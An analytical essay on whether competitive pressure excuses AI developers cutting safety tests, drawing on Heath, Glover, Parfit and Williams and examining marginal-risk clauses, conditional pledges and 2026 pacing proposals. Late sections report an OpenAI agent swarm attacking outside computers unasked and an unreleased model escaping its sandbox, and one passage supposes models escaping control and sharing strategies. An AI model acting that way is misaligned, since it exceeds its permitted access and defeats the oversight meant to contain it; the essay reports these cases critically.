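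In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) denies that a rival's violation of moral rules gives anyone permission to do the same. He thinks it provides "at best an excuse". But he also thinks competition permits some conduct that would be wrong elsewhere, and he tries to explain which conduct it permits.

Heath starts by claiming that competition is a collective action problem that society deliberately leaves unresolved. Suppose several people plan to run a race. If nobody trains, the most naturally talented runner will probably win. A less talented runner can improve his chances by training three hours a day, but the talented one must then train three hours too. If someone goes up to four hours, the others follow. When they all train equally, the most talented runner still wins, and everyone has given up hours of every day.

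For the runners, training is therefore a form of defection, and they might all prefer an agreement to train less. Heath gives the example of the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British university athletes have an unspoken norm that limits training and put social pressure on an outsider who trains hard. Audiences sympathise with the outsider. Spectators benefit when athletes compete to run faster, and for Heath such benefits to people who aren't competing are the reason for having the competition.

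Markets work in a similar way. Two sellers who both charge high prices may each be left with unsold goods. If one cuts its price to sell more, the other has to respond, and both end up with lower profits. Buyers gain from the lower prices, and everyone gains from prices that reflect how scarce things are. Heath points out that antitrust law widely prohibits sellers from agreeing not to compete in this way. A shop that undercuts the shop across the street is serving the purpose of competition, whereas a household that treated its neighbours as rivals for water would be acting badly.

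Performance-enhancing drugs put the same pressure on rivals as training does. Once one athlete takes steroids, the others must take them to have a good chance of winning. But training usually improves an athlete's health, while the drugs can seriously damage it in the long term. Heath calls a competition healthy if its benefits to outsiders outweigh the losses to the competitors, and unhealthy otherwise. Competitors face pressure from rivals in both kinds of competition, so that pressure alone cannot show that a response is legitimate.

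### Cutting safety to compete

The doping comparison understates what is wrong with skipping safety tests, because athletes who take steroids mainly damage their own health. Heath has a closer example from Hungary, where an epidemic of lead poisoning broke out in 1994, shortly after the country privatised its food production. Investigators traced it to paprika, to which manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the colour. The practice was so common that officials ordered all paprika removed from shops and destroyed.

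Heath thinks competition forced some manufacturers to add paint, as their rivals did, to keep their place in the market. But the practice poisoned the customers whose interests were supposed to justify the competition.

Heath's main rule for firms is that they should not exploit *market failures*, conditions that let a firm profit without serving the purposes of the market. One is an information asymmetry, such as a buyer's inability to see that paprika contains lead. Another is a *negative externality*, an uncompensated cost to people outside a transaction. Heath includes threats to safety among these costs. When one firm saves money by imposing such costs on others, its rivals come under pressure to do the same.

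Suppose the developer's tests cost $6 million. If its engineers find a way to run equally good tests in three weeks for $2 million, it has genuinely lowered its costs and may use the advantage to beat its rivals. It may also drop a test that duplicates another. If it skips the tests altogether, it saves $6 million but transfers a risk to its customers and the public. Heath notes that managers are usually best placed to tell a real cost reduction from such a transfer. But they also have a financial interest in calling a transfer a saving, which is a good reason for someone else to check.

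Firms should also follow the spirit of the rules. Heath's example is athletes without asthma who use asthma drugs to improve their breathing. The rules allow this only because officials cannot reliably tell who needs the drugs. A developer that had promised to test every "new model" would be doing something similar if it called its next model an update to avoid testing it.

Heath acknowledges that keeping to these limits can mean losing. A surgeon who performs unnecessary operations does not usually put other surgeons under pressure to do the same, whereas an athlete who takes steroids puts every rival at a disadvantage. Heath thinks this competitive pressure may give managers a legitimate excuse for breaking ethical rules, though it never makes the breach permissible. He also admits that his rules are so demanding that competition would probably prevent any company from following all of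 them in the near term.

Competitive pressure is a more credible excuse from a firm that wants the pressure to end. Heath criticises firms for lobbying against rules designed to correct market failures, as the petroleum industry did with the ban on leaded petrol and American carmakers did with compulsory seat belts. A developer that says it cannot test while its rivals don't, and then lobbies against a law that would make all of them test, is helping to maintain the pressure it complains about.

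### Efficiency and severe harm

Heath's account depends on economic efficiency. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Economists have proved that markets reach such outcomes under ideal conditions, which include perfect competition and no uncompensated costs to outsiders. Heath derives his rules for business from those conditions.

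Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that efficient markets can still severely harm people. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, loses her only income and starves. Bob has broken none of Heath's rules. The market has moved from one efficient outcome to another, so Ann's death did not result from a market failure.

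Heath could answer that the government should redistribute money to people like Ann. Endörfer and Larue reply that redistribution makes some people worse off, which weakens Heath's claim that efficiency is less controversial than other moral aims because it offers gains to everyone. Their example supports a duty to help Ann more clearly than it supports a duty for Bob to stop selling apples, since his customers want them and a welfare payment would save her. The example still shows that efficiency alone is an inadequate standard for judging how competition affects people.

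The weakness matters more when a rival misbehaves. Heath accepts the economists' "second best" theorem, under which correcting one market failure may not improve efficiency if others remain. Suppose a careful developer keeps its two-month tests and its customers move to a rival that runs none. More people may then use an untested model than if the careful developer had cut its tests to one month and kept its customers. If efficiency were the only reason for the careful developer's duty to test fully, the rival's recklessness could remove that duty, and Heath would have trouble explaining why the developer should still take what he calls the high road.

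A net gain does not by itself justify an early release that puts other people at risk. Suppose the release benefits a million users by $50 each and causes $30 million of expected harm to other people. The net gain is $20 million, but the people at risk are still worse off unless someone compensates them, and the developer cannot treat the users' gains as permission from those people.

Endörfer and Larue propose that firms should make mutually beneficial deals without discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, and without exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. The limit on harm gives the careful developer a reason to keep testing even if this would not make the whole market efficient. The developer may still drop a test that prevents no significant harm, whether or not its rivals have dropped theirs.

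## The argument that restraint makes no difference

A careful developer whose customers leave for an untested model may conclude that its own tests protect nobody. It can then use that conclusion to defend dropping the tests.

1. The harm will happen whether or not I take part.
2. If my taking part does not change the harm, the harm cannot make it wrong.
3. So the harm gives me no reason to stay out.

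People usually shorten this argument to "if I don't, someone else will." It is bolder than Green's defence of joining in because it doesn't also require a serious loss. Even if it succeeds, it answers only one objection. A developer that had promised to run its tests and then skipped them would still have broken its promise.

### Whether the harm would happen anyway

The best-known test case comes from Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George is a chemist who needs work. His wife has taken a job to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research "with greater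 zeal".

If the colleague is right, George would do slightly more harm by refusing the job than by taking it. But the colleague could easily be wrong about the replacement. Suppose George would advance the weapons by 100 units and a keener chemist would advance them by 120. Refusing then increases the expected harm only if the laboratory is more than 83 per cent likely to find the keener chemist. At 80 per cent, refusing reduces the expected harm from 100 units to 96.

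Jonathan Glover discussed a similar scientist in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He points out that the scientist's choice has side effects even if someone else would do the same research. A scientist who refuses could look for more useful work, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal might also slightly discredit weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepts that these effects will not always be decisive, and that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by taking the job.

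Some side effects feed on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Self-fulfilling forecasts of defection work the same way, so the first premise may be true only because enough developers believed it. It is also hard to predict where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow.

### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

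People often say that an act makes no difference when they mean that nobody would notice the difference. Glover separates these claims by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate either wins or loses, so a single vote can have no effect on who governs. In a power shortage, the only threshold is what people can notice. Someone who runs a heater after the authorities have asked everyone to save electricity might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody can detect that, but every extra heater makes the blackout a little longer.

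Glover shows what is wrong with counting such effects as zero by imagining 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each take one villager's lunch. A week later they return, now doubting that the first raid was moral. Each lunch consists of 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go hungry again, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone.

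Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, which counts each act as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero (course notes, Pomona College, 2021). Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one whole lunch, as in the first raid. The philosopher Derek Parfit also argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit's conclusion but finds his three main arguments for it highly questionable.

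Divisibility applies when harm increases by degrees, but it does not settle cases in which one person's act leaves the outcome unchanged. Kagan (2011) describes the problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If enough people act in a certain way, the results are bad, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each man can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway.

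Parfit's first answer, in 1984, was that each gunman acts wrongly because the two of them together kill. Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* explains the error Parfit thought he had found, which is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, the only relevant effects are those of that particular act. But Parfit had changed his mind by 1988, when he wrote in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

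The draft distinguishes what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given our evidence. Suppose a flood is about to drown a group of miners, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate because it saves nine for certain and each of the others saves five on average, even though we know that one of the other two would save ten.

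The same distinction weakens the no-difference argument, because people rarely know that the harm is certain. When a harm is very large, the fact that it will probably happen anyway is a weak excuse for contributing to it. If the other gunman has a 5 per cent chance of missing, holding fire gives the victim a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Now suppose a rival's model is 95 per cent likely to enable a $30 billion attack, and the developer's own untested model would make the attack certain. Running the tests then reduces the expected damage by $1.5 billion, far more than the $40 million in sales that the developer might lose.

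This reply fails if the harm really is certain. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* discusses Julia Nefsky's proposal that an act can do something useful towards an outcome even if it makes no difference to whether the outcome occurs. If she is right, restraint that makes no difference to whether the harm occurs is not necessarily pointless.

Parfit suggests that when each of us does the best he can given what the other does, we may still have acted wrongly together, because together we could have done better. Suppose two developers sell equally dangerous models, and either model is enough to enable the attack. Neither developer would prevent the attack by withdrawing its model alone, but they would prevent it if both withdrew. So even if each is right that its own restraint would make no difference, that is a reason for them to seek an agreement.

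Bernard Williams objects to the second premise for a different reason. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he concludes that it would be wrong to tell George to take the job. The utilitarian answer requires George to set aside convictions he has built his life around just because someone else is eager to do the research. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises part of the complaint as an objection to utilitarianism holding us responsible for things other people do. Williams thinks any answer must take seriously the difference between my killing someone and someone else's killing them because of what I do.

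He did not think this difference was always decisive. In the case that Green borrowed from him, where a man can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, he thought the utilitarian was probably right that the man should shoot. Glover is less sympathetic to refusal. He thinks people who insist on keeping their own hands clean often leave others to suffer for it. He would see an admirable trait in a man who could not bring himself to shoot, but not in one who gave up nineteen lives to keep his integrity.

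Williams's point about integrity applies more naturally to a company's engineers than to the company itself, which has no childhood convictions or family strain. The point about responsibility applies better to a company, because a developer whose model injures someone has caused that injury, even if the victim would otherwise have used a rival's equally dangerous model.

### Replacement in a competitive market

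If "someone else will" were a good enough excuse, competition should strengthen it, because customers would have more sellers to turn to. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) examine this reasoning, which they call the replacement logic. It assumes that sellers care about the consequences of their behaviour but cannot act on that concern without losing customers, and that customers gain from sellers' misconduct or are attracted by it. Such customers include dictators who buy weapons, patients who want unnecessary opioids and shoppers who believe misleading advertisements.

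A stricter standard can increase total harm if it drives customers to a less careful rival. Suppose a careful seller has 1,000 customers and causes $10 of harm to outsiders per customer, while its rival causes $30. A stricter standard would reduce the careful seller's harm to $8 per customer, but 150 customers would leave for the rival. Total harm from these 1,000 customers would rise from $10,000 to $11,300, so a seller that cared about the total would have a moral reason not to adopt the standard. But if the seller could keep all 1,000 customers by cutting its price, total harm would fall to $8,000.

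Dewatripont and Tirole therefore let each seller choose both a price and a level of care, *a*. Let W(*a*) be the social benefit of that care per item sold, α the weight the seller gives to it compared with profit, c(*a*) the cost of making each item and φ(*a*) the amount by which care makes the item less attractive to customers. The seller's best level of care satisfies

αW′(*a*) = c′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

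The left-hand side of the condition is the value the seller places on a little more care, and the right-hand side is the cost of providing that care plus the price cut needed to stop customers leaving. The condition does not include the number of customers or how easily they switch to rivals. In the main result, the intensity of competition therefore has no effect on the level of care.

Suppose an extra check costs $1 per customer, makes the product worth $2 less to each customer, and prevents harm that the seller values avoiding at $4 per customer. The seller can add the check, cut its price by $2 and keep all its customers. It gives up $3 of profit per customer to prevent harm it values at $4, which is worthwhile whether its original profit per customer was $50 under weak competition or $5 under strong competition. Competition makes customers quicker to leave, but it also lowers the profit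 on each one, so the seller loses less money when a customer leaves. In the model, these two effects cancel exactly. A seller that doesn't care about harm would skip the check with or without competition.

Now suppose fierce competition cuts the profit per customer to $2. Adding the check would mean losing $1 on every sale, which a seller with no outside funds can't do for long. Highly ethical sellers are therefore an exception to the main result, because competition can force them to provide less care than they want to. The same is true of non-profits, which already charge no more than their costs and can't cut prices to make up for being stricter. When customers are drawn to lower standards, Dewatripont and Tirole find that very intense competition pushes every seller towards the standard of the least ethical for-profit firm. Even one such firm entering a market of non-profits can have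 this effect. They recommend protecting ethical suppliers from such rivals instead of weakening competition in general.

The main result also requires flexible prices. If a regulator fixes prices, sellers can compete for such customers only by lowering their standards, and more competition makes them do so. A developer that offers its chatbot for free is in a similar position, because it cannot lower its price to make up for a stricter safeguard.

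The model also assumes that the cost of extra care rises in proportion to the number of items sold, which fits AI safety badly. A developer may pay the same $6 million for its tests however many customers it has. That is 60 cents per customer with 10 million customers and $3 with 2 million. A developer that values the protection at $1 per customer would run the tests in the first case and skip them in the second. New rivals that take its customers could therefore lower its standards even if its values didn't change.

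The experimental evidence is mixed, and the model can partly explain why. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a study by Bartling and colleagues in which sellers chose both a price and whether to make a clean or a polluting product. More competition did not make the sellers less concerned about the people the pollution harmed. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, participants could take 10 euros or give it up to save a mouse. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave theirs up. Participants in this experiment had no price to adjust, and each group member could reasonably expect the mouse to die anyway because someone else would take the money.

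### Competitors' models as a baseline

AI developers have written a version of the no-difference argument into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. The frameworks use *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

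OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, and could lower its safeguards only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

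Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made adoption of its protocols depend partly on "whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still said the social value of some measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also allowed lower security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

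Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, or was "on track to imminently pass" one. This went further than OpenAI's policy because Anthropic could act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI had to confirm that the other developer had already acted. If Anthropic used the clause, it undertook to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The clause was still in the May 2025 version, which preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

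Meta's framework resembles Parfit's case of the two gunmen. A model reached the framework's "critical" threshold only if a specified threat would not occur "without this particular model". Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this condition. Read literally, the condition would put two models below the threshold if each could enable the same attack, because neither would be necessary for it.

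The developers have a reasonable case. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a would-be attacker has little reason to struggle with a protected one. Its safeguards then cost money, delay releases and may obstruct legitimate users without preventing many attacks. A developer could do more good by spending the money on something else. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, and Williams and colleagues think assessing it is generally sensible.

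They object to using a competitor as the baseline. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that another airline had killed more passengers.

### Verifying that nothing would change

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to rely on a rival's weak safeguards must show that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

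Capabilities are difficult to judge even from inside a company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. An outsider may have to rely on a rival's own announcements, which can exaggerate what the model does. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and use different methods to achieve similar results. If a developer had an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of the three points, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of being right about all three. The developer also has a commercial motive to overestimate the rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

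Even accurate information about the rival would not settle the third point, because total risk stays flat only if it does not grow with the number of people using weakly protected models. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 if its safeguards are weak and one in a million if they are strong. A rival with weak safeguards has 10 million users and the careful developer has 20 million, so together they harm 120 people. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to match, they harm 300, and the additional 180 are all its own users. Williams and colleagues expect this pattern for accidents such as bad health advice or damage to users' mental health.

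The developers' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, since an attacker may need only one unprotected model. But the attacker must know about that model and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. An attacker might use a famous model without realising that a less familiar one would be more helpful. They also think a second weakly protected model would probably help an attacker further, because the attacker could combine the two models' different strengths.

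Risks can also compound when models act on their own. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent, almost twice the chance for a single model. The risk could be greater if escaped models exchanged code or strategies.

Courts have faced a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine could say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had protected him. Some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. A developer that had introduced a safeguard and then removed it might be especially vulnerable to such a claim, because it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

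### How small increases add up

Suppose five developers lower their safeguards one after another, and each decision raises the total risk by 10 per cent. Each developer compares the new level of risk with the one just before its decision and judges the increase to be small. But the increases compound, so the five decisions together raise the risk by 61 per cent, and eight would more than double it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up.

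Safeguards can also collapse quickly, because a competitor baseline lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest. On its own, OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would do little to prevent this. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attacks and a rival's blocked 50 per cent, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 per cent and still be more protective. The share of attacks getting through would rise from 1 per cent to 40 per cent. OpenAI would have to rely on its separate condition about overall risk to prevent this, and that condition requires the hardest judgement.

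A fixed baseline would make gradual erosion easier to see. If all five developers had to compare the total risk with its original level of 100 and keep it at or below 110, the first could still lower its safeguards, but the second could not, because doing so would raise the total to 121.

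## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that fears its rivals will drop their safeguards can account for this in its own pledge. Suppose it wants to promise two months of safety tests for each new model. It could word the promise in four ways.

| Form | Wording | What the developer does at first |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "We will run the tests." | Tests |
| If you will | "We will run the tests if our rival does." | Waits |
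| Unless you stop | "We will run the tests unless our rival stops running its own." | Tests |
| Threshold | "We will run the tests once four of the five leading developers have signed." | Waits for the fourth signature |

The "unless you stop" pledge has an escape clause and expresses a trigger strategy. It is worded almost the same as the "if you will" pledge, but the two can lead to opposite results.

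### Promises that wait for each other

Suppose two developers each say, "We will run the tests if you do." These promises require only that the developers do the same thing, so both keep their word even if neither runs the tests. If neither is testing when they make the promises, each can wait for the other indefinitely without breaking its promise.

Two developers that promise to test "unless you stop" both start by testing, and they continue until one of them stops or seems to. If one promises to test "unless you stop" and the other promises to test "if you do," the first may test its first model while the second waits and releases an untested one. If each then copies the other's last move, they take turns testing, as two tit-for-tat players take turns cooperating after a mistake, until one of them overlooks an untested release.

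A joint starting date removes the stalemate. The developers could agree to test every model released after 1 March, provided both have signed by 1 February. Each developer's commitment then depends on the other's signature, which it can check before it has to act. A developer that signs alone is not bound to test, so signing is safe for any developer that prefers mutual restraint to mutual defection. A developer in a deadlock, which prefers mutual defection, would have no such reason to sign.

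In an assurance game, the date may be enough to make both keep the agreement, because each now expects the other to start. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by signing and then skipping the tests, so the agreement would also need a penalty.

With more than two developers, it matters how many must join before the commitment takes effect. Suppose five developers are considering a limit that costs each participant $40 million, and each participant's restraint is worth $15 million to each of the five, including itself. A developer that acts alone loses $25 million. Two participants lose $10 million each, but three gain $5 million each and five gain $35 million each.

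A threshold of three protects the first signatories from a loss, but it gives the other two developers no financial reason to join. A fourth developer gets $45 million by staying out while three hold back, and only $20 million by joining them. A threshold of five removes the incentive to stay out, because the limit takes effect only if all five join. But it also lets one unwilling developer block the limit.

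### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has taken several of these forms. The 2023 version said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. By then the policy also had an escape clause that applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

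Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, a developer of the most capable systems would need to make a convincing case that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

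An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. They refer to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
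| Strong evidence shows that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind Anthropic. Anthropic then cannot say that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or that all its competitors are careful, so none of the three commitments requires it to delay. A promise to pause would have hurt Anthropic most in a close race like this one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader in a close race also needs the least confidence in its rival for slowing down to be worth trying, because the rival can soon join it in holding back.

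Anthropic's commitment to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen before any rival releases anything. City AM reported a narrower condition, that Anthropic would no longer halt work if a competitor had already released a similar model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on competitors.

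The policy puts some checks on decisions in a close race. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### The company's reasons and the critics' case

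Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise is that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on a forecast about its rivals, without having observed a defection.

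Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. If the pressure was the problem, Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and let someone outside the company judge what its models could do.

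The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A commenter in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant to bind itself only if others did, it could have said so. The commenter read the old policy as unconditional, and that reading fits the policy's summary better than its escape clause.

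Gallagher partly agrees with Anthropic. She thinks the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She also notes that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. That prediction also weakens Anthropic's case, because the competitive pressure was foreseeable when the company made its promise, and by Hobbes's standard Anthropic would need to point to a new fact that had appeared since then.

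### Whether rivals can release a company from a public promise

As discussed earlier, a rival's misconduct does not release a developer from a promise to the public. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, every major US developer promised world leaders that it would maintain and follow its safety framework, and a rival's misconduct does not release it from that promise either.

Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to change it, which is a fair defence against the charge that it broke its own procedure. But the public cannot rely much on a promise that its maker can rewrite without warning. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so Anthropic need not give any notice. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, had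 to give six months' notice before leaving their missile treaty.

Anthropic's better defence is that keeping the pledge would make the public less safe. Suppose its own models add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 10. Pausing would remove the 2 points, but it would also end safety research that lowers the rivals' risk. Pausing would still be safer unless that research would lower the rivals' risk by more than 2 points, however reckless the rivals are. Rivals' conduct can therefore be part of the evidence for changing the pledge, but Anthropic also has to show how much its continued work would reduce the risk. The policy says that pausing alone "could result in" a less safe world, but that possibility still needs to be investigated.

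### Pacing the frontier

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He wanted developers to take enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not to halt training.

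Anthropic committed, without waiting for others, to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, an agreement that would need government support for legal reasons. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

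OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them. One company moved unconditionally, and its main rival followed within days. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so this is weak evidence that either company would slow down if the other did.

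In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote that the companies seemed to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That is closer to an assurance game, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a company would race even if it were sure its rival would slow down. If Martin is right about what the companies want, evaluators who can confirm what each is doing might be enough to support a limit.

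Elon Musk also endorsed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would hide more of each company's progress from its rivals, which would make pacing harder to sustain.

Other critics asked why the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead. A limit that held every company at its current position would protect that lead, so Anthropic's proposal is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than the same proposal would be from a company that was behind.

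### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI had already slowed down alone. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, said the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

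Neither pause depended on what another company did, so a leading developer can slow down for a while without assurances from its rivals. But OpenAI's own models had misbehaved, which gave it a reason to pause that a company worried only about its rivals would not have. It also had not promised to stay paused, and could resume whenever it judged its safeguards adequate. In the same November statement, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and it called for shared standards.

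President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Because the companies signed together, none had to go first. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that later ignored it would damage its reputation but face no legal penalty.

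### From October to December 2026

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The report gave outsiders some information about the company's progress that was directly relevant to Amodei's concern.

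Both companies kept releasing models. In *AI #196*, thezvi noted that Anthropic released two on 9 November and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 later that month. These releases did not break Amodei's proposal, which allowed progress to continue, but they make it hard to tell from a company's products whether it has slowed down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Neither step depended on rivals doing the same.

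In February Anthropic had said it could not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry on its own. Its November steps are consistent with that because they are much smaller. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait, in effect unconditionally, while Amodei asked for a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The short wait limits what Anthropic loses if its rivals refuse a longer one, but it also limits how much safety the public gains in the meantime.

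Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of fourteen days per generation wholly inadequate. In his example, self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. The offer would then add at most 84 days in total, whereas the proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days.

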